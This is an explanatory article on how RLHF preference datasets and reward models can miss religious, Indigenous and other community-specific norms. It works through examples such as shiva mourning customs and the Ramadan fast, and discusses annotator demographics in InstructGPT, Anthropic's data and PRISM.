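# Coverage gaps in preference data and reward models for religious practice, Indigenous customs and other culturally specific norms

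## How human judgements become a reward score

Recorded human choices shape much of a chat assistant's manner. Developers show people two or more answers to the same question, record which one they prefer, and train the assistant's language model to produce more answers like it. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. It suits qualities that nobody can define with an exact rule, such as tact or clarity.

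Norms are among those qualities. A norm is a community's shared rule or expectation about what is appropriate to do or say in a given situation. The community may be smaller than a country, spread over several, or divided within itself. Some communities' norms come up often in the recorded choices, but others, including many religious and Indigenous norms, may hardly come up at all, in which case training does little to steer an assistant towards them. How much this matters depends on the method that converts a choice between two answers into a number.

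### One question, two answers

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. A freshly trained language model can only continue text, so developers first train it on good examples to answer questions. Next they collect human preferences and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally they adjust the language model so that its answers get high scores from the reward model.

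The standard version of this method comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) presented it as a way to make models do what users ask. Human judges preferred the outputs of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Suppose a user asks a model what to send a colleague whose father has died and whose family is sitting shiva, the week of mourning that follows a burial in Jewish tradition. The model writes two candidate answers. One suggests white lilies and a handwritten card, and offers a graceful sentence for the card. The other suggests a meal, tells the user to ask first whether the family keeps kosher, and advises against flowers. In many Jewish communities the second answer is right, because visitors bring food to a house of mourning and flowers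 are not customary.

An annotator, a person who records such judgements, reads both answers and picks one. Each record in the preference dataset consists of the question, the chosen answer and the rejected answer.

Real datasets contain many thousands of these records. Ouyang and colleagues used 33,000 prompts to train their reward model, and their annotators ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The researchers wrote that the tuned model reflects the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", chiefly the annotators and the researchers themselves.

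Annotators often rate how much better one answer is on a five- or eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that developers usually discard the strength of the preference and keep only its direction. Meta used the strength in training Llama 2 and dropped it for Llama 3, when the benefit shrank. The label "chosen" means only that the annotator judged an answer better than the alternative shown, so a chosen answer may still be wrong. If both answers had recommended flowers, one of them would still have been recorded as chosen.

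### The Bradley-Terry model

A pick is a yes or a no, and training needs a score. The usual bridge is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It gives each item a hidden positive strength, p, and sets the probability that A beats B at A's share of the two strengths combined:

P(A beats B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

If we write each strength as e^r, where r can be any number, the formula becomes

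P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of r_A − r_B, where r is the reward. If the reward model gives the lilies answer 1.4 and the meal answer 0.6, the difference is 0.8, and the predicted probability that an annotator picks the lilies answer is 0.69.

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding ten to both leaves it unchanged, so a reward of 1.4 has meaning only relative to the rewards for other answers to the same question. Two bad answers can be as far apart in reward as a good one and a bad one.

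The reward model itself is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer on top, which reads the question and one answer and puts out a single number. Training starts from rewards that are more or less arbitrary and corrects them pair by pair. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

loss = −log P(chosen beats rejected) = −log [1 / (1 + e^−(r_chosen − r_rejected))]

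with the natural logarithm, averaged over the dataset. The loss is near zero when the reward model already scores the chosen answer far above the rejected one. It grows quickly when the order is wrong:

| Reward of lilies minus reward of meal | Predicted chance that the annotator picks lilies | Loss if the annotator picks lilies | Loss if the annotator picks the meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
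| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 4.02 |

After each batch of pairs, the training algorithm adjusts the reward model's weights slightly to lower the loss. The push on the reward difference equals one minus the probability the model gave to the actual choice, so choices given a lower probability move the scores more. If the lilies score 0.8 higher than the meal, a pick for the lilies widens the gap with a push of 0.31, while a pick for the meal narrows it with a push of 0.69.

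The weights are shared across all questions, so a choice in favour of the lilies also slightly raises the scores of other answers that resemble the chosen one, perhaps because they are warm or because they mention flowers. Which resemblance affects the scores depends on all the other pairs. The calculation does not include the annotator's reason for choosing.

### Scalar and generative reward models

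A reward model that outputs only a number is called a scalar reward model. *RRC* (2026) contrasts it with a generative reward model, which gives its judgement as text. The generative model receives written instructions, the question and both answers, then writes a comparison that ends by choosing one answer.

A program can get a score by reading the model's verdict directly from the text. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes a finer method, which takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the verdict "A". If that probability is 0.8, the score is −0.22; if it is 0.5, the score is −0.69. In mixed designs, which *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists as a special type, the model writes a critique and also gives a number.

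Generative reward models are attractive because they give a rationale along with the verdict, as *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) also notes. Their standards are partly written in their instructions, which anyone can read. One influential set, which Lambert reprints, tells the model to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It doesn't mention whether an answer suits the customs of the people involved, though a developer could add that. Language models with such instructions also serve as AI judges, which label pairs in place of human annotators. Lambert finds that generative reward models tend to score lower than scalar ones on tests of reward models.

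### From the score to the assistant

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N, which leaves the language model unchanged. The language model writes N answers to the same question, the reward model scores each one, and the user sees only the highest-scoring answer. This takes extra computing time, since with N = 8 seven answers per question are discarded. Developers can also train the language model on the highest-scoring answers so that it produces such answers at the first attempt, a variant called rejection sampling.

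In reinforcement learning, the model being tuned, called the policy, answers questions and the reward model scores the answers. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring answers less likely. This process repeats over many batches of questions.

Annotators have no part in this stage. Ouyang and colleagues ran it on 31,000 prompts without human labels, so the reward model supplied every score, all for answers to questions the annotators had never judged.

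Because the reward model only approximates human judgement, a policy optimised for its scores without constraint can produce poor text that still scores highly. Lambert mentions repeated phrases, sudden switches of language and too many special characters.

Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy drifts from the starting model. This is called the KL penalty, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the starting model to write a particular answer, the natural logarithm of that ratio is 2.3, and a penalty weight of 0.1 lowers the answer's reward by roughly 0.23. An answer needs extra reward to offset the penalty for becoming more likely. A heavier weight keeps the policy closer to the starting model, so more of that model's habits remain, both good and bad.

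A third approach, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), does without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method, which is based on a formula for the policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty. Rearranging the formula gives the reward implied by any policy, which is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability of writing an answer and the starting model's. DPO puts this implied reward into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy directly on the annotators' pairs. In effect, it raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, measured against the starting model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that this comparison with the starting model builds the restraint on drifting into the loss.

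DPO takes less computing power and is simpler to run, and many well-known models have used it, although Lambert rates its results slightly below those of reinforcement learning. It learns from the same records as a reward model would, so it is affected by the same gaps in them.

DPO training may still depend on a reward model indirectly. In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) took 10,000 prompts, had a language model write four answers to each, and used a reward model to select the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. They then used these pairs as the training data for DPO. The reward model therefore determined every preference in the policy's training data, although the DPO training did not use the reward model directly.

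Reward can come from automatic checks as well as from preferences. For mathematics and programming, developers increasingly reward a model when a check finds its answer correct. No such check exists for a question like what to send to a house of mourning, so someone has to judge the answer.

### Why a norm can be invisible

Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to apply this method to cultural norms in *CRISP*. They trained a scalar reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss on social situations from 19 cultures, using an AI judge to score the answers. In one secular example, colleagues at a German workplace give a departing employee a gift. One answer advises opening it immediately in front of the group, while the other advises thanking everyone warmly and opening it later in private.

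Under the norm Yuan and colleagues use, it is appropriate to open the gift immediately. Their reward model scored that answer higher, while the general-purpose reward models they compared it with scored politely waiting higher. Yuan and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen. They also warn that their data may oversimplify practices that vary within a culture.

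A person could understandably make the same choice, because the second answer is courteous, modest and well phrased. An annotator who grew up where people open presents in private would find it considerate and the other answer slightly pushy, and wouldn't realise they had missed anything. An annotator could miss the problem with the lilies in the same way, because lilies would be a kind gift somewhere else.

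Factual errors are sometimes easier to catch, because an annotator who doubts a date can look it up. An answer that breaks a norm the annotator does not hold raises no doubt, because it meets every standard the annotator does hold. An annotator would only think to search for "flowers at a shiva" if they already suspected that flowers might be a problem.

The user's question rarely states the norm a rater needs to judge the answers. People who live by a norm seldom state it because they take it for granted among themselves, and people who don't know it can't state it. The person who asked what to send mentioned shiva but said nothing about food or flowers, so the text on the screen gives the rater no basis for choosing between the two answers.

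An annotator who knows that flowers are not customary at shiva may still choose an answer that suggests lilies over one that suggests a meal, because it is better written or because the Jewish families she knows welcome flowers. Another annotator may choose it because he has never heard of shiva. All three choices produce the same record, with the lilies answer chosen and the meal answer rejected, so the reward model trains on them identically.

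## What a coverage gap is and what it is not

The number of questions on a topic is a poor measure of whether a preference dataset covers a norm. How the two answers to each question differ and who chose between them matter more. A dataset could contain a thousand questions about mourning and still teach a reward model nothing about shiva if both answers to every question recommend flowers, or if the annotators have never heard of shiva. In either case, the annotators' choices will reflect tone, length and clarity.

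### Definitions

A norm-deciding comparison is a pair of answers that members of a community would use a particular norm to choose between. The answer suggesting a meal and the answer suggesting lilies form such a pair for many Jewish communities. Two answers to the same question that both suggest a meal do not.

Yuan and colleagues built comparisons of this kind to test their cultural reward model. For each social situation, they wrote an appropriate answer that follows the norm, a generic answer that is plausible but omits the decisive action, and an opposite answer that breaks the norm. They kept the answers similar in fluency, style and length. General-purpose reward models could do well at ranking the appropriate answer above the generic one, but were much less reliable at ranking it above the opposite one. The comparison with the opposite answer is the better test of a norm, because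 an answer that names a definite action can rank above a vague one simply by being more useful.

A preference dataset has a coverage gap when it contains too few comparisons in which a community's norm determines the better response and the person judging knows the norm and how the community applies it. Each gap concerns one community and one norm, so the same dataset may cover Jewish dietary rules well and have a gap for Jewish mourning customs. People with this knowledge are usually members of the community, though a hospital chaplain of another faith might know enough about shiva to choose correctly.

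An AI judge that is given the norm in writing is a borderline case. Yuan and colleagues found that their judge's ratings agreed with human ratings about as well as the humans' ratings agreed with each other. Such a judge can apply the norm consistently, but if the written version is wrong or out of date, the error affects every pair.

The number of comparisons that counts as too few varies by norm. A reward model may learn one mourning custom from comparisons about similar customs, but it probably needs more comparisons specifically about a rule that contradicts most ordinary advice on good manners.

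A reward gap is a reward model's failure, whatever the cause, to rank responses as the community would when the community's norm determines which response is better. Researchers can find a coverage gap by inspecting the dataset, and a reward gap by having the trained model score pairs of responses that the community has already ranked.

### One gap without the other

The language model underneath a reward model is trained on a great deal of text about the world's customs, so the reward model may rank two responses correctly even if nobody recorded a judgement on the norm involved.

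Results from a widely used reward model make this likely. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained the model on about 82,000 pairs. Almost 60,000 came from a collection of AI-written questions and answers, of which half were mathematics, 14% programming and under 8% requests for advice. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the model on CARB, a benchmark covering ten cultures, where a reward model must pick the one appropriate answer out of four. The Skywork model averaged 73%, compared with 25% for guessing.

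Neither team reports searching the training pairs for particular norms, and CARB also includes questions on idioms and toxic language. The score therefore doesn't prove that the model correctly ranked norms missing from those pairs. But the model is unlikely to have learned much about customs in Thailand or Vietnam from a dataset made up largely of mathematics and code.

A reward model can also inherit bias from its earlier training. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on identical preference data, starting from two different language models, Llama and Gemma. When scoring answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Llama-based model gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, and the Gemma-based model to words about relationships. With 77,000 preference pairs, the difference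 shrank but did not disappear. Two reward models trained on the same dataset, with the same coverage gaps, can therefore have different reward gaps.

In the reverse case, suppose ten annotators compare the lilies with the meal. The three who know about shiva choose the meal, and the other seven choose the lilies. The Bradley-Terry loss for this pair is lowest when the predicted chance of choosing the lilies is 0.7, which puts their reward 0.85 above the meal's. If this happens across many pairs, the dataset contains plenty of competent judgements on the norm, but the reward model still gets it wrong because the other annotators outvoted those who knew it.

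### Where coverage can fail

**No competent annotator.** Sometimes the annotator is another model. In the Skywork dataset, an older reward model determined the chosen and rejected answers in the 60,000 AI-written pairs, and GPT-4 judged another 8,500 pairs. Together these make up 83% of the data. If the older reward model ranks a norm wrongly, a reward model trained on the data learns the mistake as if it were a preference.

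One kind of coverage gap occurs when no prompt raises the norm. Before building its multilingual preference dataset, *CARE* (2025) sorted the questions in existing cultural resources by type and found few about social norms or the everyday practices that locals take for granted. Its own dataset has 16.6 times as many of these questions as six earlier resources combined. Those six were collections of example answers and cultural facts, so the count shows what material was available to developers, not what their preference datasets contained.

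**Sometimes no candidate answer respects the norm.** Annotators can only choose among the answers they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want secular comfort. If every candidate is secular, this difference can't appear in either group's choices. Recruiting a more varied group of annotators doesn't help. PRISM, a preference dataset with annotators in 38 countries, took its first answers from a pool of 21 models. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) notes that PRISM was designed on the assumption that varied people and models would produce varied preferences and answers, but the answers turned out to be much alike.

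In the shiva example, a developer could keep all ten choices as separate records, in which case the data covers the norm but the majority outvotes it. If the developer merges the choices and keeps only the majority's, the three competent judgements never reach the reward model, and the data doesn't cover the norm.

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, examined what such merging would discard. Twenty Malaysians rated answers to 107 questions as acceptable or not. Each question had three answers, and three people rated each answer. For 85 of the questions, more than one answer was acceptable to at least two of the three raters, so keeping only one would have discarded an answer with majority support. On a question about a village proverb, all three raters accepted an answer giving practical advice, and two also accepted one that explained the proverb as a gentle invitation,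 not an insult.

The figure of 85 shows that people often find several answers acceptable, but only individual cases like the proverb can show that a discarded answer rested on a norm of its own. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they rated. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 81% of questions would have had two or more majority-approved answers, and the study found 79%.

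### Hard cases

Suppose a dataset's annotators include a practising Muslim who never sees a question on fasting. The dataset has a coverage gap for the Ramadan fast, even though a table of annotators by religion would show Muslims as represented.

Now suppose the Muslim annotator does see a question about fasting. A user writes that he is fasting for Ramadan and has football training at three every afternoon, and asks how to keep his energy up. One answer recommends a banana and plenty of water an hour before training. The other recommends a sports drink at half-time. A fasting Muslim neither eats nor drinks between dawn and sunset, so both answers are useless to him. If the annotator has to choose, she may pick the better organised one. The dataset then contains a Muslim's judgement on a question about fasting, but the coverage gap is as wide as before. Letting her mark both answers as bad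 would record her view more accurately, but it still wouldn't give the reward model a good answer to learn from.

Communities also disagree about their own norms. Some Muslims begin Ramadan when observers nearby sight the new moon, while others follow an announcement from abroad or an astronomical calculation, so two neighbours may start a day apart. A community here is any group that shares norms, so each of these groups counts as a separate community on this question. A dataset with judgements only from people who follow the calculation has a gap for the other groups.

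A reward gap is harder to establish in such a case. When a user doesn't mention which practice they follow, no ranking of the possible dates would suit everyone, and the best answer may be to suggest asking the local mosque. Dividing a community further also has a limit, because if every member has a different view, they have personal preferences but no shared norm to cover.

National labels easily hide divisions like these. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 49% of young Malaysians supported special privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and other groups with indigenous status) and 48% supported equal treatment. A single "Malaysian preference" on that question would misrepresent about half of these young people.

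Finally, a community may not want outsiders to record a norm, such as a ceremonial rule that only initiated members may know. The dataset then has a shortage by definition, but nobody has a duty to fill it, and filling it could be wrong. Developers could still collect comparisons that favour referring the user to the people responsible for the ceremony, without writing down the restricted rule.

### Stereotypes, ignorance, language and disagreement

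A model can omit a norm without any hostility, though hostile stereotypes are the most familiar way for a model to treat a religion or a people badly. Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, asked GPT-5.4 what someone should do if they feel they got a lot wrong over the past year. The model suggested sorting the mistakes into groups, apologising to people and writing a personal rulebook. It did not mention confession, repentance or prayer, and a "spiritual advisor" appeared only in a closing list of people to talk to.

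Wingate and colleagues describe such answers as silent on religion rather than hostile to it, so a test for slurs or stereotypes would not flag them. The omission appears in the finished assistant's answers, and a gap in its preference data is only one possible cause. Conversely, a dataset might include hundreds of careful comparisons about fasting, and the model trained on it might still portray Muslims as violent when it writes fiction.

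A coverage gap is also different from ignorance. A model may correctly explain what visitors bring to a house of mourning even if its preference data has no comparisons on the subject. Knowing a norm doesn't guarantee using it, as *CultureForest* (2026) found with everyday situations from 53 countries and regions. Leading models chose the right answer from a list more than 90% of the time. When they had to write their own answers, they broke a relevant norm less than 1% of the time, but in roughly 26 to 47% of cases they neither followed nor broke it. In a separate check, GPT-5.2 knew the fewest norms of the leading models but judged most accurately whether behaviour was appropriate.

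Conversely, a model trained on excellent comparisons about conduct during Ramadan might give the wrong date for the start of next year's fast. That is a factual error, which a calendar can correct without new preference data.

A coverage gap is different from poor performance in a language, though the two can look alike. The lilies answer is wrong even in flawless English, whereas an assistant that writes clumsy Hebrew but advises bringing food has a language problem, not a cultural one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues provide evidence that language skill and cultural knowledge can differ in reward models. In Arabic, Chinese and Japanese, the Skywork model scored 90.1 on a translated test of general quality and 72.6 on CARB. The general test offers two answers and CARB offers four, so it is safer to compare models within each test than to compare these two scores. A much smaller model that the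 researchers trained partly on cultural comparisons scored lower than Skywork on the general test, at 80.4, but higher on CARB, at 78.8.

Disagreement among annotators is easy to measure, so researchers may be tempted to use it instead of searching for norms directly. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) took annotators' choices from seven countries and treated a choice as culturally distinctive if it went against a general-purpose reward model. They used the general model as a reference point without assuming it was correct, and they acknowledged that some conflicts may be annotators' mistakes.

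Their results also show the shortcut's limits. A reward model trained only on the conflicting choices predicted an average of 47% of preferences across the seven countries, compared with 62% for one trained on all the choices. People in one country share many of their preferences with people elsewhere, and a norm can matter greatly to a community even if the general model already ranks it correctly.

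Annotators may all agree even when there is a coverage gap. For example, five annotators who have never heard of shiva may all prefer a response that suggests sending lilies, although flowers are not traditional in Jewish mourning. Disagreement doesn't necessarily indicate a gap either, since two Jewish annotators who both know the customs of shiva may disagree over two meal suggestions because one of them likes shorter answers.

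### Does every dataset have gaps everywhere?

A sceptic could object that every dataset omits almost everything. There are thousands of communities, each with many norms, and the 33,000 prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model could address only a tiny fraction of them. If nearly every combination of community and norm has a coverage gap, finding one more is unsurprising.

The sceptic is right about the numbers, so the term "coverage gap" is useful only if we can tell which gaps matter. Wingate and colleagues faced the same difficulty with answers, since any finite answer leaves something out. They asked 1,125 people in the United States whether they would expect the answers to 343 questions to mention religion, then kept the 150 questions on which the models fell furthest short of those expectations.

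Expectation is a loose filter. One question that passed it was "How old is the universe?", which GPT-5.4 answered with about 13.8 billion years. Wingate and colleagues argue that many believers bring their faith to that question too, but someone who wants the scientific figure has received it, and a paragraph on creation stories would not change what they do next.

A stricter test is whether the omission changes an answer that people rely on. The footballer who follows the advice to drink water breaks his fast. The colleague who asks what to send to a house of mourning doesn't know the custom, so they are unlikely to notice that lilies are a mistake. Most missing combinations of community and norm fail this test, because nobody asks an assistant about them or because ordinary courtesy already leads to the right answer.

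Coverage gaps may be hard to find with existing tools. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a review that classed 97.1% of 105 cultural alignment benchmarks as focused on majority groups. A developer who relied on those benchmarks could easily miss an error that matters mainly to a smaller community.

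## Who the annotators are

Whether a preference dataset covers a norm depends partly on who judged the answers. Most of what outsiders know about the annotators for commercial assistants dates from 2022, when the annotator groups were very small.

### The first commercial datasets

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to judge answers for InstructGPT, through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Nineteen of them replied to a voluntary survey from Ouyang and colleagues. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and none identified as Indigenous or Middle Eastern. The published results cover gender, age and education but not religion. About nine in ten people in Bangladesh are Muslim, so some of these annotators probably knew the rules of the Ramadan fast. Nobody outside OpenAI can check, because the company hasn't published the comparisons.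 To save money, OpenAI had most comparisons judged by only one person each.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relied on an even smaller core group for its helpfulness and harmlessness data. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes around 30 "select" workers who received the high-priority tasks. Roughly half came from Upwork and half from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The Mechanical Turk workers usually supplied 80 to 85% of the group's weekly comparisons, because they took on more work and their pay encouraged quick conversations.

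*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) compares the published demographics of several early datasets. More than 80% of the feedback in Anthropic's came from 28 people in the United States, none of whom identified as Native American or Middle Eastern. If that share also holds for the roughly 160,000 comparisons Anthropic released, each of the 28 made over 4,500 judgements on average. A group this small had no members from most communities, but one annotator who knew a norm could have applied it many times. The released data doesn't help trace this because it includes no demographic information about annotators (*MixDPO*, 2026).

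A few people can produce most of the data even when the headcount is larger. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports that 324 US workers tried to provoke harmful answers from Anthropic's models, but about 50 of them made roughly 80% of the attempts. By Kirk and colleagues' figures, 2.6% of the 115 workers who gave their demographics were Native American, or three people. The published totals don't show whether any of the three were among the 50 or so most active workers.

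### PRISM

Kirk and colleagues built PRISM to bring a wider range of people into preference data. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 participants through Prolific, a platform for paid online research. The participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. They first answered a survey about their background and values. The researchers then asked each participant to have six conversations with AI models: two on any subject, two on a subject that reflected their values, and two on a subject that was controversial in their community, culture or country. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

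Every rating links to a pseudonymous profile that includes the participant's religion and ethnicity in their own words. Participants described their religion in 137 ways, which the researchers sorted into broader groups. Half the participants were non-religious (762) and about a third were Christian (487). There were also 42 Jews, 31 Muslims, 12 Buddhists and 5 Hindus. Eight people identified as Indigenous or First Peoples. A random sample of 1,500 people worldwide would have contained nearly 400 Muslims, more than 200 Hindus and about three Jews.

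The recruitment rules explain much of this. Participants had to be fluent in English, have a laptop or desktop computer, and be listed on Prolific as living in the country where they were born. Nearly 70% of the Prolific workers who met the language and residence conditions were in the United States or the United Kingdom, and every eligible worker in Africa was in South Africa. None of PRISM's participants lived in Indonesia, Pakistan, India, Bangladesh or Nigeria, the five countries with the most Muslims.

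Kirk and colleagues ran 33 separate national studies and spread the participant places across world regions so that a few countries would not dominate. The relatively large number of Jewish participants is probably a side effect of this design, since 61 people in the dataset lived in Israel. Regional labels can hide this kind of imbalance. In PRISM, 94% of the participants born in the "Middle East" came from Israel.

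### Newer datasets

Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang, Milli and colleagues built, has about 3,500 annotators, but they come from only five countries. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) covered 20 countries in *PLURAL* by using survey answers instead of annotators. The answers came from the Integrated Values Survey, for which interviewers questioned nationally representative samples in 92 countries, mostly face to face. The researchers selected 100 respondents from each of the 20 countries, matched to the population by sex, age and education. Language models then converted these respondents' answers into about 500,000 comparisons, each consisting of an invented question, an answer that fits one respondent's views and an answer that conflicts with them.

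Face-to-face interviews reach people an online panel would miss, but the respondents never saw the two answers, so a language model had to infer which one they would prefer. Agarwal and colleagues also kept only the questions about what people ought to do and dropped those about personal practice, such as how often respondents attend religious services. The comparisons can therefore reflect a respondent's belief that children should learn obedience, but not her knowledge of what to bring to a house of mourning.

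A hundred people is also a small sample for minorities within a country. If a community makes up 1% of the population, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including no one from it.

### What developers disclose

Academic researchers now publish more about their annotators than the leading companies do. For *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) searched the public documents for six model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The search covered releases up to GPT-5 (August 2025). One of its ten questions was how developers hire, select and prepare annotators, and almost all the detailed answers came from documents published in 2022 and 2023.

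OpenAI gave no further information about who its annotators are after InstructGPT. Anthropic states in its documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 that outside platforms engage and manage the workers. Google wrote that it considers gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity for "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives", but Chalkidis couldn't establish whether these include preference data. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 and described the workers' entry tests, but didn't give the number of workers or their backgrounds. Chalkidis found no information about the annotators for Gemma or Qwen. Google had disclosed more in *LaMDA* (2022), a paper on an earlier chat model, which includes demographic tables for its groups of raters and acknowledges that the raters may not reflect the users.

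The most recent documents don't say how companies use human preferences, or whether they still do. Chalkidis thinks this is less because of trade secrecy than because technical reports now concentrate on new abilities and developers have replaced much of the human data with data from models. Journalists have reported that companies outsource annotation around the world, mainly to poorer countries. Today's annotators may therefore be more varied than those of 2022, but there are no figures to confirm it.

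Developers can improve disclosure after a release. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that Nvidia first published only the average of five annotators' scores for its HelpSteer2 dataset and later added the individual scores. These can show that one annotator in five objected to an answer.

Missing records about annotators make it harder to find the cause of a fault in a reward model. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on comparisons in mainstream American English and on machine translations of them into African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. The models were on average 4 percentage points less accurate on the translations. Annotators' prejudice against the dialect could have caused this, but so could the underlying language models or unnatural translations. Knowing who the annotators were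 would at least narrow the possibilities.

### How many members a sample contains

Even a random sample of annotators would contain few people from a small community. Suppose a developer draws 1,500 annotators at random from the world's population, and a community makes up 0.1% of that population, or about eight million people. On average, the sample would include 1,500 × 0.001 = 1.5 members of the community. The chance that it includes none is 0.999^1500, or about 22%.

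Now suppose each annotator judges 20 comparisons, and one comparison in 500 raises a particular norm of this community. The expected number of judgements on that norm by members is

1.5 × 20 × 1/500 = 0.06

The full dataset would hold 30,000 judgements. About 60 would concern the norm, and people outside the community would make nearly all of them. The developer would need 25,000 annotators to expect even one judgement by a member.

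Quota sampling, which reserves places for chosen groups, removes the risk of having no members. Changing the questions has a separate effect:

| How the developer collects the data | Members among the annotators | Share of their comparisons that raise the norm | Expected judgements on the norm by members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 1.5 | 1 in 500 | 0.06 |
| Quota of 50 members | 50 | 1 in 500 | 2 |
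| Random sample, targeted questions | 1.5 | 1 in 2 | 15 |
| Quota of 50 members, targeted questions | 50 | 1 in 2 | 500 |

The quota alone raises the expected number of judgements more than thirtyfold, but only to two. Targeted questions alone yield fifteen, but probably all from one or two people, whose views might be unusual. With both measures, the developer gets 500 judgements from 50 people, enough to see whether members agree.

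A quota also guarantees representation only for the categories the developer chose. PRISM's samples in the United States and the United Kingdom follow the census on age, ethnicity and gender, so their religious make-up was left to chance. Even a quota for Muslims wouldn't ensure that the sample included someone who dates Ramadan by astronomical calculation.

The estimate for PRISM is similarly low. Its participants averaged just under six conversations each, so the 31 Muslims would have held about 180. If one conversation in 500 were about the Ramadan fast, the expected number would be 0.36. The true rate may be higher, because participants chose their own subjects and may have raised their religion more often. But Kirk and colleagues collected the data between 22 November and 22 December 2023, months away from Ramadan. They noticed that the season influenced what people discussed, and Christmas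 celebrations emerged as a topic.

### Membership and competence

These calculations count every member as someone who knows the norm. In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues generally assigned participants to any religion they mentioned, without separating belief from cultural belonging. A participant who wrote "Jewish, but an atheist" would have counted as Jewish. Such a person may have attended many shivas and know what visitors bring, perhaps better than a recent convert does. But a lapsed member is a poor guide to other norms. Someone who stopped fasting at fifteen may not know how observant adults fit sport or medication around the Ramadan fast.

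Online panels tend to miss the people who follow a norm most strictly. Some strictly Orthodox Jewish communities, for instance, discourage internet use. PRISM required a laptop or desktop, which excluded people who go online only by phone, as many do in rural parts of poorer countries. Agarwal and colleagues chose five countries for testing models trained on PLURAL but could not find enough Prolific participants in Malaysia or Zimbabwe, so they ran the human evaluation only in India, Brazil and Japan.

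Broad categories are also a problem. PRISM's eight Indigenous participants can belong to only a few of the world's thousands of Indigenous peoples, and for some analyses the researchers grouped them with Middle Eastern and Arab participants under "Other". *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* recommends stating the uncertainty of results for such small groups. It also warns that a model can match a country's overall opinions while misjudging every group within it, because the errors cancel out.

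A developer could test for competence directly, by asking candidates what visitors bring to a house of mourning. OpenAI partly did this because it could not legally hire contractors by demographic criteria. It asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech for. This question asked about knowledge rather than identity, but candidates assessed themselves, and it covered offensive language rather than custom. Some builders of Islamic alignment data go further and rely on expert curators.

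### What guidelines do to a competent judgement

Annotators who know a norm may still not apply it, depending on how the developer selects and instructs them. Ouyang and colleagues favoured candidates whose rankings matched their own, with a flexible cut-off at 75% agreement. A candidate who ranked answers by a norm the researchers didn't know would have scored lower on agreement, but only if the test included such a case.

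For borderline cases in the final evaluations, the written instructions suggested that annotators ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. A good customer assistant probably brings to mind politeness and clarity, and the answer recommending lilies has both. The instructions also asked for sensitivity to international differences, but the examples were the meaning of "football" and which country's president a user means.

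Ouyang and colleagues also generally told annotators to skip tasks they lacked the expertise for. An annotator who doesn't recognise the word "shiva" might skip a task about it, but one who assumes that flowers are appropriate for any mourning would complete it.

Anthropic gave its workers more freedom. According to Chalkidis, it mostly let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, hoping to get more varied data. PRISM also had no guidelines on what makes a good answer. This freedom lets a knowledgeable annotator apply her community's norms, but Anthropic's workers all lived in one country.

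Some researchers explicitly ask people to set their own views aside. When Agarwal and colleagues had people compare models, they asked which answer was more typical of values commonly held in the participant's country. They chose this wording because the personal opinions of a small group can't represent a nation. But a Muslim participant in India would have had to estimate what most Indians think, and most Indians are Hindu. Her answer would have left out what she knew about her own community's norms. Agarwal and colleagues were testing finished models, but a developer who used the same question to collect training data would record her choice as further evidence of the majority's view.

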